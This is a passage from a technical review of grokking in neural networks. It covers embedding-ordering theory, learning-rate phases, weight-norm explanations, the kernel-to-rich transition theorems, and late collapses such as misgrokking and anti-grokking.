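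The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 possible pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set would determine a unique, evenly spaced arrangement, and found that this frequency rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of the pairs, or 22 pairs. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed abruptly near 40%. Below the threshold, μ₃ is usually zero, so longer training does not help.

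The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Liu and colleagues give an example training set for six numbers in which seven of the 21 distinct pairs are enough to fix the whole arrangement. The critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues is a different threshold, because it depends on circuit efficiency.

The threshold should be lower in larger tables. A group of m training pairs with the same sum gives m − 1 independent equations, and there are 2p − 1 possible sums, so roughly 3p pairs are enough to give the p − 2 equations that fix the arrangement. That is about half the table for p = 10, but only 6% for p = 100. Random training sets need somewhat more because some of their equations are redundant.

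Real networks seem to need more data to learn modular addition than this count suggests, although the required share of the table may also fall as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues observed grokking with 2p^(5/3) training pairs, which is 41% of the table at p = 113 and would be 20% at p = 1,000. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues found that networks generalised late when trained on 30–50% of the table and immediately when trained on 60% or more. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500 as the training set grew beyond its critical size, while the time to memorise barely changed.

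The threshold also depends on the network. The effective theory cannot explain this because H depends only on the training pairs. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers with larger hidden layers needed less data to generalise on modular addition.

The threshold also depends on the task. In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) estimated it by counting the bits needed to describe what the network must learn. They trained networks on yes-or-no relations among 30 items. Assigning each item to one of three classes takes about 48 bits, and specifying a complete ranking takes about 108. Each training example supplies at most one bit, so a ranking should need more examples. The trained networks roughly followed these estimates but needed more data than the minimum, partly because examples contain overlapping information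 and partly because the network must also learn the type of relation.

### Four phases and two competing speeds

The effective theory assumes a very slow decoder. To find out what happens with faster ones, Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², along with the decoder's weight decay. They sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 10⁵ steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 10⁵ steps | Less than 10³ steps between the two |
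|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

These labels depend on how long the experimenter waits. The best-known run of Power and colleagues would count as memorisation here, because its test accuracy had barely improved by step 100,000.

A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorisation. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalised, but only after a long time, because the decoder learned slowly. Comprehension required embeddings that learned faster than the decoder, though not by too much. When Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, the grokking phase lay between comprehension and memorisation. A fast decoder with strong weight decay could not fit the training data.

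At low decoder learning rates, small batches led to grokking and large batches led to comprehension. If random noise carried networks out of the plateau, the noisier small batches should have shortened the delay instead.

Baek and colleagues extended the theory by letting the decoder learn as well. Consider two items that belong to the same class and should therefore have the same embedding. Let c be the gap between their embeddings and a the decoder's sensitivity to that gap. With learning rates η_E for the embeddings and η_D for the decoder,

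dc/dt = −η_E a²c

da/dt = −2η_D c²a

The network can fit both items by closing the gap or by making the decoder insensitive to it. Only the first merges the embeddings, so that whatever the decoder learns about one item also applies to the other. The outcome depends on a quantity that stays constant during training:

C = a²/(2η_D) − c²/η_E

If C is positive, the gap between the embeddings closes. If C is negative, the decoder's sensitivity falls to zero first and the embeddings remain apart. Starting from a = c = 1, the embeddings merge only if η_E is more than 2η_D. With equal learning rates, the gap stops shrinking at 0.71 of its initial size.

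These equations also suggest why grokking lies next to memorisation. From the same starting point, the gap eventually closes at the rate η_E − 2η_D, which approaches zero at the boundary between generalisation and memorisation, so just inside the generalising region the embeddings still merge, but very slowly. Baek and colleagues found that the boundary in trained networks depended on the ratio of the two learning rates, as predicted.

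The analysis holds only for two nearby embeddings and a decoder that is approximately linear between them. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) derived a similar competition for deep networks by treating the layers before and after a chosen hidden layer as arbitrary smooth functions. In their formula, when two inputs have the same target, merging also depends on the two learning rates, the initial gap and the initial sensitivity of the later layers. With two fitted constants, the equations closely matched several kinds of network trained on two examples, but the match was only qualitative for two handwritten digits within a larger dataset.

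### From a line to a circle

The effective theory does not apply directly to modular addition. Exact parallelograms would require the step from each number's embedding to the next to be the same, including the step from p − 1 back to 0. Because these equal steps return to their starting point, each must be zero, so all the embeddings would coincide.

Networks arrange the numbers around a circle instead, where the embeddings do not form exact parallelograms. On a 12-hour clock face of radius 1, with each number represented by an arrow from the centre, 3 + 3 gives an arrow of length 2 pointing towards 3. The sum 1 + 5 gives an arrow pointing the same way, but of length 1. A decoder that uses only the direction treats the two as equal, whereas the effective loss counts the difference in length as an error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest replacing ordinary distance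 with one that reflects how the decoder responds.

Their evidence for modular addition therefore comes from experiments. They trained a transformer on addition mod 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. When the embeddings and the decoder had the same optimiser settings, the network grokked. A two-dimensional projection of the embeddings showed no visible order after the network had fitted its training data, but showed a circle once the network generalised perfectly. Weight decay on the decoder alone made generalisation much faster. With enough dropout, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps, and the delay between fitting the training data and generalising disappeared.

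The projection shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it can miss a small ordered component. When Liu and colleagues projected the untrained embeddings onto the main directions of the trained ones, much of the circle was already there. This fits He and colleagues' later finding that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron adopts. The time at which the circle becomes visible is therefore a poor guide to when the ordering began.

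The theory is also less exact outside addition. For permutations of three objects, Liu and colleagues used matrices as embeddings and found a threshold near 50% of the table. Accuracy was often higher than the theory predicted from the parallelograms, so the network must have had some other way to generalise.

### How far tuning explains the plateau

Because grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, Liu and colleagues suggested that it is an undesirable phase caused by poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training. The dropout result and experiments that act directly on the embeddings support this.

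AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, found that embeddings received smaller updates than the other weights, and that giving them a higher learning rate sped up generalisation. They also trained a network on modular addition without embeddings, using numerical values as inputs. Training and test accuracy then rose together. Numerical inputs already contain the order that embeddings have to learn, so this result is consistent with slow ordering causing the delay. The same network failed on modular multiplication, where numerical order is of little use.

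AlquBoj and colleagues attribute part of the delay to small batches, which leave out many symbols, so the embeddings of those symbols receive no new gradient. But the run by Lyu and colleagues showed that a delay can occur without small batches.

A more direct intervention is to start with embeddings that already contain some useful structure. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small, weak model until it partially generalised, then used its embeddings to initialise those of a larger model. They proved that this removes the delay on a synthetic version of XOR, the task of telling whether two bits differ.

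*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that higher learning rates reduce the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over a run. This evidence is less informative because a higher learning rate speeds up all of training. If a network followed the same path twice as fast, the average gap over a fixed number of epochs would halve with nothing else changed.

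The dependence on the learning rate η is a weak test of the effective theory. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the time to grok modular addition at p = 97 was roughly proportional to 1/η, as in the formula 1/(ημ₃), but any process that follows gradient flow would give the same result. The time was also roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay strength λ over a range of values. The effective theory may describe how embeddings become ordered in the toy model, but it leaves out weight decay, one of the main influences on the delay in modular addition.

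Tuning the learning rate cannot make μ₃ positive if the training pairs leave the arrangement undetermined. The range of data that produces a delay also varies between set-ups. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on 20% of the table for p = 97 because larger shares removed the delay. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained on the same share for p = 113, did not generalise before training ended. The two studies used different models and training settings, so neither gives a general rule for avoiding the plateau.

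Even with good tuning, the embeddings still have to become ordered by forming parallelograms. In the comprehension phase, they do so at about the time the decoder fits the training data. Tuning can therefore explain why only some runs have a plateau, while the slow ordering of embeddings explains what happens during it.

### Representation learning and readout calibration

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, apply the idea of competing speeds to the other end of the network. They write the network as

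f(x) = Wφ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation, the list of features that enters the last layer, and W is the readout, the final linear layer that turns features into scores. The dividing line differs from that of Liu and colleagues, whose decoder includes all the layers after the embeddings. Here, the middle layers belong to the representation.

Chou and colleagues tracked the representation by measuring its critical dimension. They projected the features onto randomly chosen directions and found how many directions were needed for a linear boundary to separate two classes about half the time. A low number means the classes are well separated, so many different readouts would work. Unlike the Fourier measures of Nanda and colleagues, this measure doesn't require knowing what algorithm the network uses.

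They trained transformers and simpler networks on addition mod 113, permutations of five objects and sparse parity. The critical dimension usually fell gradually throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already gone through 20% to 80% of its total fall when measured on training examples, and 5% to 50% when measured on test examples. These figures include the initial period when the network was still fitting its training data, so the share during the plateau itself is smaller. Even so, they are evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features hardly change until test accuracy rises.

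The readout adapted to the training examples much sooner. Chou and colleagues measured how well the features were organised for training a new readout, on both training and test examples. The advantage for training examples was typically greatest after training accuracy had reached its maximum and before test accuracy rose, and it faded as the network generalised. They call the readout's adjustment to the current features "readout calibration". In their view, grokking occurs when the readout calibrates faster than the features improve.

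Runs without grokking had a much smaller gap between training and test examples, but they often differed from the grokking runs in several ways. For the simpler network on permutations, the grokking run trained on 42% of the table, while the comparison run trained on 75% and had an output layer whose weights started 100 times smaller. The comparison links the gap to grokking but doesn't show which change was responsible.

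Features can also get worse during the delay. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training on only 1,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times their usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased, and a new linear readout trained on the frozen features became less accurate. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. Late generalisation alone would not have revealed that the features deteriorated during the early plateau.

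### Predicting the model size at which grokking begins

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether two separately measured speeds could predict when a delay appears. They trained two-layer transformers of different widths on half of the modular division table. The generalisation time, T_gen, was the number of epochs taken to reach 99% validation accuracy. To isolate memorisation, they trained the same models on the same number of examples with random inputs and labels, and recorded the time, T_mem, taken to reach 99% training accuracy.

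Larger models were faster at both, but memorisation sped up more. Song and Ye estimated that their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. If f is the fraction of a model's capacity that the random labels would fill, their measurements roughly followed

T_mem ≈ 12.1e^(11.1f)

At p = 113, the labels contain about 43,000 bits. They would fill 30% of the capacity of a model with 184,000 parameters, which would need about 340 epochs to memorise them. In a model three times as large, they would fill 10% of the capacity, and memorisation would be nine times faster, taking about 37 epochs. Under the fitted law for generalisation, in which T_gen falls as the model size to the power 1.11, the same increase in size would make generalisation only about 3.4 times faster.

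Small models therefore generalised before they could have memorised the data, even when they had enough capacity to store it. For each of ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye compared the predicted model size, at which T_mem and T_gen were equal, with the size of the smallest model that showed a delay in all ten random starts. The order of the primes was almost the same by either size (rank correlation 0.988), but the predicted size was typically about 48% too large.

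This is further evidence against treating the delay as a fault to be tuned away. Shrinking a model can remove the delay by slowing memorisation, but the smaller model also takes longer to generalise. A practitioner who wants good test accuracy soon may do better with the larger model, even though its test accuracy plateaus first.

The fitted laws also predicted that for larger tables, with a prime above about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), T_mem and T_gen would no longer cross and no model size would show a consistent delay. Song and Ye found five exceptions between 173 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199, although some individual runs still had a delay at 199. Every model trained on half of its table, so a larger prime also meant more training examples.

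Many of the delays near the predicted size lasted only a few epochs, far less than in the classic examples of grokking. The measured delays also depend on how dropout is handled. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy with dropout on and validation accuracy with it off, which makes memorisation look slower. On the random labels, measuring training accuracy with dropout off made T_mem two to 14 times shorter.

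The prediction is not fully independent of the outcome either, because T_gen and the delay come from the same validation curves. It was also less accurate when Song and Ye varied weight decay. They could identify both model sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the rank correlation fell to 0.81. The predicted sizes were too large by amounts that depended on the weight decay, so each training set-up would need its own calibration.

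## An early bias towards kernel solutions and a late bias towards small weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the plateau by weight decay, which the effective theory of embeddings leaves out. They argue that large weights let a network memorise, and that the network generalises once weight decay has shrunk them enough. Lyu and colleagues found a gap in this argument. They proved instead that training favours kernel solutions early and solutions with small weights late.

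### The Goldilocks zone

Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis had earlier identified a "Goldilocks zone", a range of weight norms in which networks generalise better than outside it. Liu and colleagues measured how loss depends on the norm by rescaling a network's weights to a chosen norm after every training step. At small norms the network could not fit its training data, and above a certain norm the training loss stayed near zero, so the curve of training loss against norm was L-shaped. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm w_c.

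A network that starts well above w_c can therefore fit its training data and still generalise badly. After that, the training loss has almost no gradient, and weight decay does most of the work. The norm falls as w(0)e^(−λt) and reaches w_c after a time

t ≈ (1/λ) log(w(0)/w_c)

where log is the natural logarithm.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training one small network to imitate another from 100 examples. It generalised quickly regardless of weight decay when its weights started at half their standard size. When they started at twice their standard size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of λ = 0.03, and sooner with λ = 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on λ, while the time to generalise was proportional to 1/λ.

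Small datasets and enlarged starting weights also produced delays on other tasks. On 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times their standard size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only at about step 1,000. On a molecular dataset, tripling the starting weights delayed the fall in test loss until about step 10,000, even without weight decay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that grokking outside algorithmic tasks depends on such inflated starting weights. These experiments show that large weights can delay generalisation, but not that ordinary training often produces a long plateau.

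In modular addition, networks grok from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the training cells raises the norm well above its starting value. They also argue that disordered embeddings need a larger decoder than ordered ones, so w_c falls as the embeddings improve. When they held a network at a small norm throughout training, grokking almost disappeared.

None of this explains why a Goldilocks zone should exist, given that a homogeneous ReLU classifier can make the same predictions at any weight norm. Lyu and colleagues raised this objection, but it is weaker for the imitation task, where the networks were not homogeneous and had to match numerical outputs.

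### Networks can grok at many norms

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning modular addition requires a particular weight norm. They trained a two-layer network on addition mod 59 with weight decay of λ = 1. In ordinary runs, test accuracy reached 90% when the norm had fallen to about 55. This value varied by only 1–2% as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table, so it looks like a threshold.

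They then repeated the training but, once the network had memorised its data, held the norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The network generalised at every norm they tried, after very different delays:

| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Between 0.85 and 1.25, each increase of 0.1 roughly doubled the time to generalise. At 1.30, no run had generalised by step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a large norm prevents generalisation. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

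A network can therefore grok without first reaching the usual norm, but a high norm slows generalisation, at least in this kind of network. Truong and colleagues found a weak effect in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size. They measured the exponential increase in the delay but did not derive it from the training equations.

### How large weights preserve the initial features

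Lyu and colleagues argue that large weights should delay generalisation because they keep the network in the kernel regime. Their theorems concern gradient flow in a homogeneous network with large starting weights αw₀ and small weight decay λ. As α grows, w₀ stays fixed and λ shrinks as a fixed power of 1/α. The network's initial output is zero. For classification, they assume two classes, an exponential loss, and training examples that a linear classifier on the initial NTK features can separate. For regression, they assume a squared-error loss and that those features are linearly independent.

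If weight decay acted alone, the weights would keep their direction and shrink to sw₀, where

s = αe^(−λt)

Training also changes their direction. Dividing the weights by s removes the shrinkage, so w/s − w₀ measures the change in direction. Because the network is homogeneous and its initial output is zero, a first-order expansion gives

f(w) = s^L f(w/s) ≈ s^L ∇f(w₀)·(w/s − w₀)

The factor s^L magnifies the effect of any change in direction, so the direction needs to change by only about 1/s^L to produce an output of ordinary size. The linearised model remains accurate as long as this change is small.

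Take α = 100 and L = 2, and ignore constant factors. Halfway to the predicted transition, s has fallen to 10. The weights have lost 90% of their size, but their direction has changed by only about 1%. Three-quarters of the way there, s is about 3.2 and the change in direction is about 10%. When s reaches 1, the required change is as large as w₀ itself, and the linearised model fails. Setting αe^(−λt) = 1 gives the transition time:

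t = (1/λ) log α

Unlike in ordinary lazy training, where the weights barely move, the weights here move a long way, almost straight towards zero. Every entry of the NTK shrinks by the same factor, s^(2(L−1)), so the relative sizes of the entries hardly change. This keeps the network acting like a linear model on its initial features.

### The early solution

Many settings of the linearised model can fit the training data, so the proof must also establish which one gradient flow reaches. Define h = s^L(w/s − w₀). The output is then approximately ∇f(w₀)·h, which is linear in h. Writing 𝓛 for the training loss without its weight-decay penalty, gradient flow gives

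dh/dt = −s^(L−1)∇𝓛(w) − Lλh

The last term is weight decay on h, so the linearised model has its own bias towards small weights, even while the network's actual weights are still large.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, in classification, the network approaches the kernel classifier with the largest margin for a given size of h. This is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, applied to the initial NTK features. In regression, the network approaches the solution with the smallest h that fits every target exactly. Both results hold at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α, for any fixed c between 0 and 1, as α goes to infinity.

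The early solution can generalise well or badly, depending on whether the initial features suit the task. Weight decay may keep shrinking the network's weights for a long time without improving those features.

### The late solution

After the linearised model fails, the preference for small weights applies to the whole network. For classification, the relevant problem is to minimise

½‖w‖², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

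For regression, the network must instead fit every target exactly. These problems favour small weights in the original network, whereas the early solution favours a small h, so their predictions can be very different.

The proof for classification begins at the end of the kernel regime, when the total loss, including the weight-decay penalty, is already very small. Under gradient flow, the total loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient:

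d𝓛_λ/dt = −‖∇𝓛_λ‖²

Little loss is left to remove, so the gradient must become small at some point soon. At that point, weight decay almost balances the pull of the training examples. With an exponential loss, the examples with the smallest margins provide nearly all of that pull. In the limit, this balance gives the KKT conditions of the margin problem.

Lyu and colleagues proved that the network comes close to such a point at some time between (1/λ) log α and (1 + c)(1/λ) log α, for any fixed positive c. In the corresponding result for regression, the point is a KKT point of the problem with exact targets.

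### Why the change is sharp

Since c can be as small as we like, the change from the early to the late solution takes a vanishing share of the total time as α grows. The norm falls steadily, but the change in direction needed to fit the data grows as e^(Lλt), so most of the change in direction happens near the end.

This kind of sharpness develops slowly as α grows. With L = 2, the rough calculation above puts the change in direction at 1% when s = 10 and 100% when s = 1. Moving between those values takes 2.3/λ for any α, which is half of the transition time when α = 100 and still a sixth when α is a million. In a real network, accuracy may also jump abruptly because a prediction switches suddenly from wrong to right.

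For very large α, the weights shrink during most of the plateau, which brings the transition closer, but the features keep their relative proportions. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the use of key frequencies grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. Their network started from weights of ordinary size, where the theory gives no reason to expect the features to stay nearly fixed for long.

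### What the theorems leave unproved

The late result guarantees a KKT point, which may not be the best solution to the optimisation problem. It also applies only to selected times within the transition window and does not show that the network stays near the same solution afterwards.

The theorems do not cover test accuracy. To prove that a network groks, one must also show that the early solution generalises badly and the late one generalises well, which depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues did not prove this for modular addition. Their smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU, although they expect a more technical analysis could include it.

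The formula gives only the leading term of the transition time in an extreme limit. For classification, the more detailed lower bound on the time spent in the kernel regime subtracts a slowly growing correction from log α. Such corrections matter in ordinary experiments, where log α is seldom very large.

### Sparse classification: from L2 to L1 margins

The two biases are easiest to compare in a diagonal linear network:

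f(x) = Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k

The model is a linear classifier whose weight on input k is w_k = u_k² − v_k². All the u_k and v_k start at α, so every w_k starts at zero. At this starting point, the NTK treats all inputs equally, so the early solution is the linear classifier with the largest L2 margin, which is the one with the smallest Σw_k² among those with a margin of at least 1 on the training data.

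The late problem minimises Σ(u_k² + v_k²). For a positive w_k, u_k² + v_k² is smallest when v_k = 0 and u_k² = w_k. For a negative w_k, it is smallest when u_k = 0 and v_k² = |w_k|. The minimum is |w_k| in both cases. The best late solution therefore minimises Σ|w_k|, which gives the largest L1 margin and favours classifiers that use few inputs.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, and that the correct label is simply the first input. In each of four training examples, the first input is +1, a different one of the other four is −1, and the remaining three are +1. The largest L2 margin comes from the weights

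(½, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

whereas the largest L1 margin comes from

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Both have a margin of 1 on every training example. On a test example in which the first input is +1 and the other four are −1, the first classifier gives a score of −½, which is wrong, and the second gives 1, which is right. The L2 solution fails because it spread its weight over inputs that happened to agree with the label in training.

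Lyu and colleagues tested the same effect with 256 training examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which determined the label. Weight decay was λ = 0.001. The starting weights had a total norm of 128, while a correct classifier that uses only the three relevant inputs can reach a margin of 1 with a norm of about 1.7. The network soon fitted its training data but failed on the test data. Much later, test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

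Standard theory supports this choice of sample size. With k relevant inputs out of d, the number of examples sufficient for the L1 solution grows as k² log d, which is about 100 here, ignoring constant factors. For the L2 solution it grows as kd, or 300,000. Fewer examples might be enough, so this doesn't prove that the L2 solution must fail with 256, but it did fail in the experiment.

The network is always linear in its inputs, but its NTK features change during training. The contribution of input k to the kernel is proportional to u_k² + v_k². This factor starts out equal for all inputs, and in the ideal late solution only the inputs that the classifier uses still contribute. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches this solution, because a KKT point may not have the largest L1 margin.

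### Completing a multiplication table

Matrix completion is a regression task in which a model must fill in the missing cells of a table. Lyu and colleagues represented the table as

W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ

and started both U and V at α times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To first order, the cell in row i and column j then depends only on the entries of U and V at (i, j) and (j, i). Two cells that are not mirror images share no weights, so their NTK entry is zero. Training on one cell has no effect on the other, and the early solution fills every unseen cell with 0 unless its mirror image is in the training data.

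The late problem minimises the sum of the squared entries of U and V. For a given symmetric table, the lowest possible value is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the table's eigenvalues. A small nuclear norm favours a low rank, much as a small L1 norm favours sparse weights. A multiplication table has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a small table:

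| Observed cells | Early solution | Multiplication table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 | 1 0 3 | 1 2 3 |
| ? ? 6 | 0 0 6 | 2 4 6 |
| 3 6 ? | 3 6 0 | 3 6 9 |

The last column is the only completion with rank 1, but its nuclear norm of 14 is not quite the smallest, since replacing the 9 with an 8 lowers it to 13.75. Favouring small norms is therefore not enough to recover the table when very few cells are observed.

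Lyu and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of the cells, or about 470, in a 97 × 97 table with entries ij/97². With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the model fitted these cells in about ten steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million steps.

To convert the predicted transition time into steps, we divide it by the learning rate η:

log(10)/(0.1 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 230,000 steps

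This is about a quarter of the observed delay. Since log 10 is only 2.3 and each further unit of time 1/λ adds 100,000 steps, the terms missing from the formula can easily be larger than the leading term. The experiment supports the predicted order of events and the rough scale of the delay, but does not test the formula precisely.

Lyu and colleagues also proved that, with enough observed cells and a slightly randomised start, gradient flow eventually recovers a low-rank table with small error. This rules out a poor KKT point as the final result, but the theorem doesn't bound how long recovery takes. The required number of cells grows at least as fast as d log² d, which is about 2,000 for d = 97 before constant factors, while the successful experiment used far fewer.

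Penalties other than ordinary weight decay can also produce the late bias. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with small penalties on the L1 norm or the nuclear norm, on problems where a sparse or low-rank solution generalises. They also found that the L2 norm often grew as models without weight decay generalised, so the L2 norm does not have to fall for a model to reach a better solution.

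### Varying the starting weights and weight decay

In Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network, test accuracy jumped later when the starting weights were larger (their scale α ranged from 1 to 100) or weight decay was weaker. Increasing weight decay made the jump happen earlier, but only up to a fairly small value. Above that value, weight decay began to interfere with fitting the training data, and training accuracy eventually collapsed.

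These trends agree with (1/λ) log α, but the formula cannot predict the time from α and λ alone. It gives zero at α = 1, where the network took about ten million steps to generalise. The theorem does not specify the natural unit for α. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.002, the leading term implies that increasing α from 1 to 100 should add about 23 million steps.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* replaces α with norms measured during training. It predicts a delay proportional to

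(1/ηλ) log(‖w_mem‖²/‖w_post‖²)

where w_mem are the weights when the network has memorised its data and w_post are the weights after it generalises. The logarithm has a limited effect. Over the measured range of the ratio, from 7.5 to 28.5, it changes the predicted delay by a factor of only about 1.7. A version that uses information available at memorisation predicted the delay with an average error of 35% across 60 runs.

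That accuracy is useful for planning a training run, but it shows little about features. The derivation treats the network as linear in its weights near a solution that fits the training data, so it could equally well describe slow change with fixed features.

### The transition without weight decay

Training with an exponential or cross-entropy loss can favour large margins even without weight decay. In a homogeneous network, gradient flow then increases the norm of the weights indefinitely, while their direction approaches a KKT point of the same margin problem. A late bias therefore remains when λ = 0, but it acts extremely slowly.

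Lyu and colleagues trained their modular-addition network without weight decay and raised the learning rate as the loss fell, because training made almost no progress at a constant learning rate. They measured training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Test accuracy rose gradually from near zero to 100% as this time increased from 10^100 to 10^10,000, rather than jumping.

This mechanism is far too slow to explain the grokking that Power et al. and Kumar et al. saw without weight decay in ordinary training runs. Those networks must have left their early solutions for another reason, such as features that kept changing as the weights grew.

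### When the late bias harms generalisation

The theory applies equally to improvement and deterioration. To produce misgrokking, Lyu and colleagues used the diagonal network again, but chose data that suit the early solution. They drew points from a normal distribution and separated the two classes by a gap of 25 along a random direction. With 32 training examples, test accuracy reached 100% early and much later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level.

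Because the direction of the gap is random, each input carries a small part of the signal. A classifier with a large L2 margin adds up these small contributions from many inputs. The later bias towards a large L1 margin concentrates the weight on fewer inputs. With only 32 training examples, some inputs can seem informative by chance, so the network can still fit the training data perfectly while losing the pattern that worked on new data.

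In this case, early stopping is the right choice. Increasing weight decay should make test accuracy fall earlier, just as it makes test accuracy rise earlier in sparse classification.

### The late collapse called anti-grokking

Hari Prakash and Charles Martin reported another late loss of generalisation in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). They extended this work in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, with starting weights eight times their usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and later fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a pattern they call anti-grokking.

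The norm rose throughout training. Some individual weights became extremely large, and patterns in the first layer began to resemble particular digits. Prakash and Martin interpret these patterns as a new form of memorisation. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and then levelled off.

They also observed a late decline in a transformer trained on addition mod 113, where average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. They describe the collapses as a return to chance, but chance is about 10% for MNIST and less than 1% for addition mod 113, so both networks kept much of what they had learned.

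In the transformer, three frequencies accounted for about 28% of the Fourier energy in the embeddings before grokking, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse. But the same frequencies continued to dominate the network's scores when averaged over the addition table, and they were much stronger than before. The circuit may therefore have survived while other components interfered with its answers. These measurements do not show that the network had lost the useful frequencies, although Prakash and Martin call the change catastrophic forgetting.

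### Two collapses with different responses to weight decay

Misgrokking and anti-grokking look alike on an accuracy plot, but they probably have different causes. In misgrokking, weight decay shrinks the network's weights and moves it towards a solution that does not suit the data. In the MNIST experiment, the anti-grokking collapse was strongest without weight decay, came as the norm increased, and almost disappeared when Prakash and Martin added a small penalty.

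The slow growth of margins without weight decay does not explain the MNIST collapse either, because that network was trained with squared error. Pushing outputs beyond their targets increases this loss, so training does not enlarge the margins indefinitely. Gradient flow would slow down as the network approached an exact fit.

The optimiser is a plausible cause of the continued movement. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so its steps can remain substantial even when the gradients are tiny. The experiment also used batches of 200 images, which add noise until the fit is exact. Repeating it with plain gradient descent on the full training set would help separate these possibilities. If the collapse disappeared, the late bias would come from the optimiser or the batches, and the theorems about gradient flow would not apply to it.

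## Delayed feature learning and unsuitable initial features

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues don't establish whether the early solution generalises badly, and they rely on weight decay to end the kernel regime within a practical time. The lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues attributes poor early generalisation to initial features that don't suit the task. In this account, the network can learn better features even without weight decay, although weight decay can speed up the change.

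### A network that favours the wrong functions

Their main example is a regression task that they can analyse exactly. The input x has D independent coordinates, each with variance 1/D, and the target depends on one hidden direction β:

y = ½(β·x)²

The network averages N hidden units and multiplies the result by the output scale κ:

f(x) = (κ/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Training changes only the weights wᵢ. When ε is small, each unit is nearly linear, which is a handicap because the target has the same value at x and −x and so has no linear part.

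Let w̄ be the average of the wᵢ, and let M be the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. The output then simplifies to

f(x) = κw̄·x + (κε/2)xᵀMx

The matrix M shows which directions the hidden units respond to, so it describes the network's features. In a wide network with random starting weights, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, which favours no direction over any other. Apart from a constant factor, the initial NTK is

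K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)²

An eigenfunction of this kernel is a function that the kernel, when averaged over the inputs, multiplies by a constant called the eigenvalue. A network with fixed features fits each eigenfunction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, and needs very roughly 1/eigenvalue training examples to learn it. Linear functions have the eigenvalue 1/D. For quadratic functions, Kumar and colleagues give 2ε/D² in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix gives 2ε²/D², which agrees with the factor ε² in the kernel.

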